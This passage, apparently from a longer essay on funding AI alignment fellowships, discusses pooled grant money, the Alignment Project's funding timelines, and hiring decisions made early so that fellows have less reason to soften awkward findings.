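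Pooled money could work well for projects this short. The Alignment Project recommends that projects the UK institute funds directly last four to six months, and says it may match independent researchers with an organisation to manage the grant. But decisions in its first round could take up to ten weeks after the application deadline, which is more than half the length of a fellowship. A fund for fellows would therefore need to approve people before they choose a mentor.

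A pledge like the Future of Life Institute's would make little sense for a company that runs a fellowship partly to find staff. Instead, before fellows write their conclusions, the company could tell them whether it will hire them. They would then have less reason to soften an awkward finding, but the company would have to decide without seeing the finished paper.
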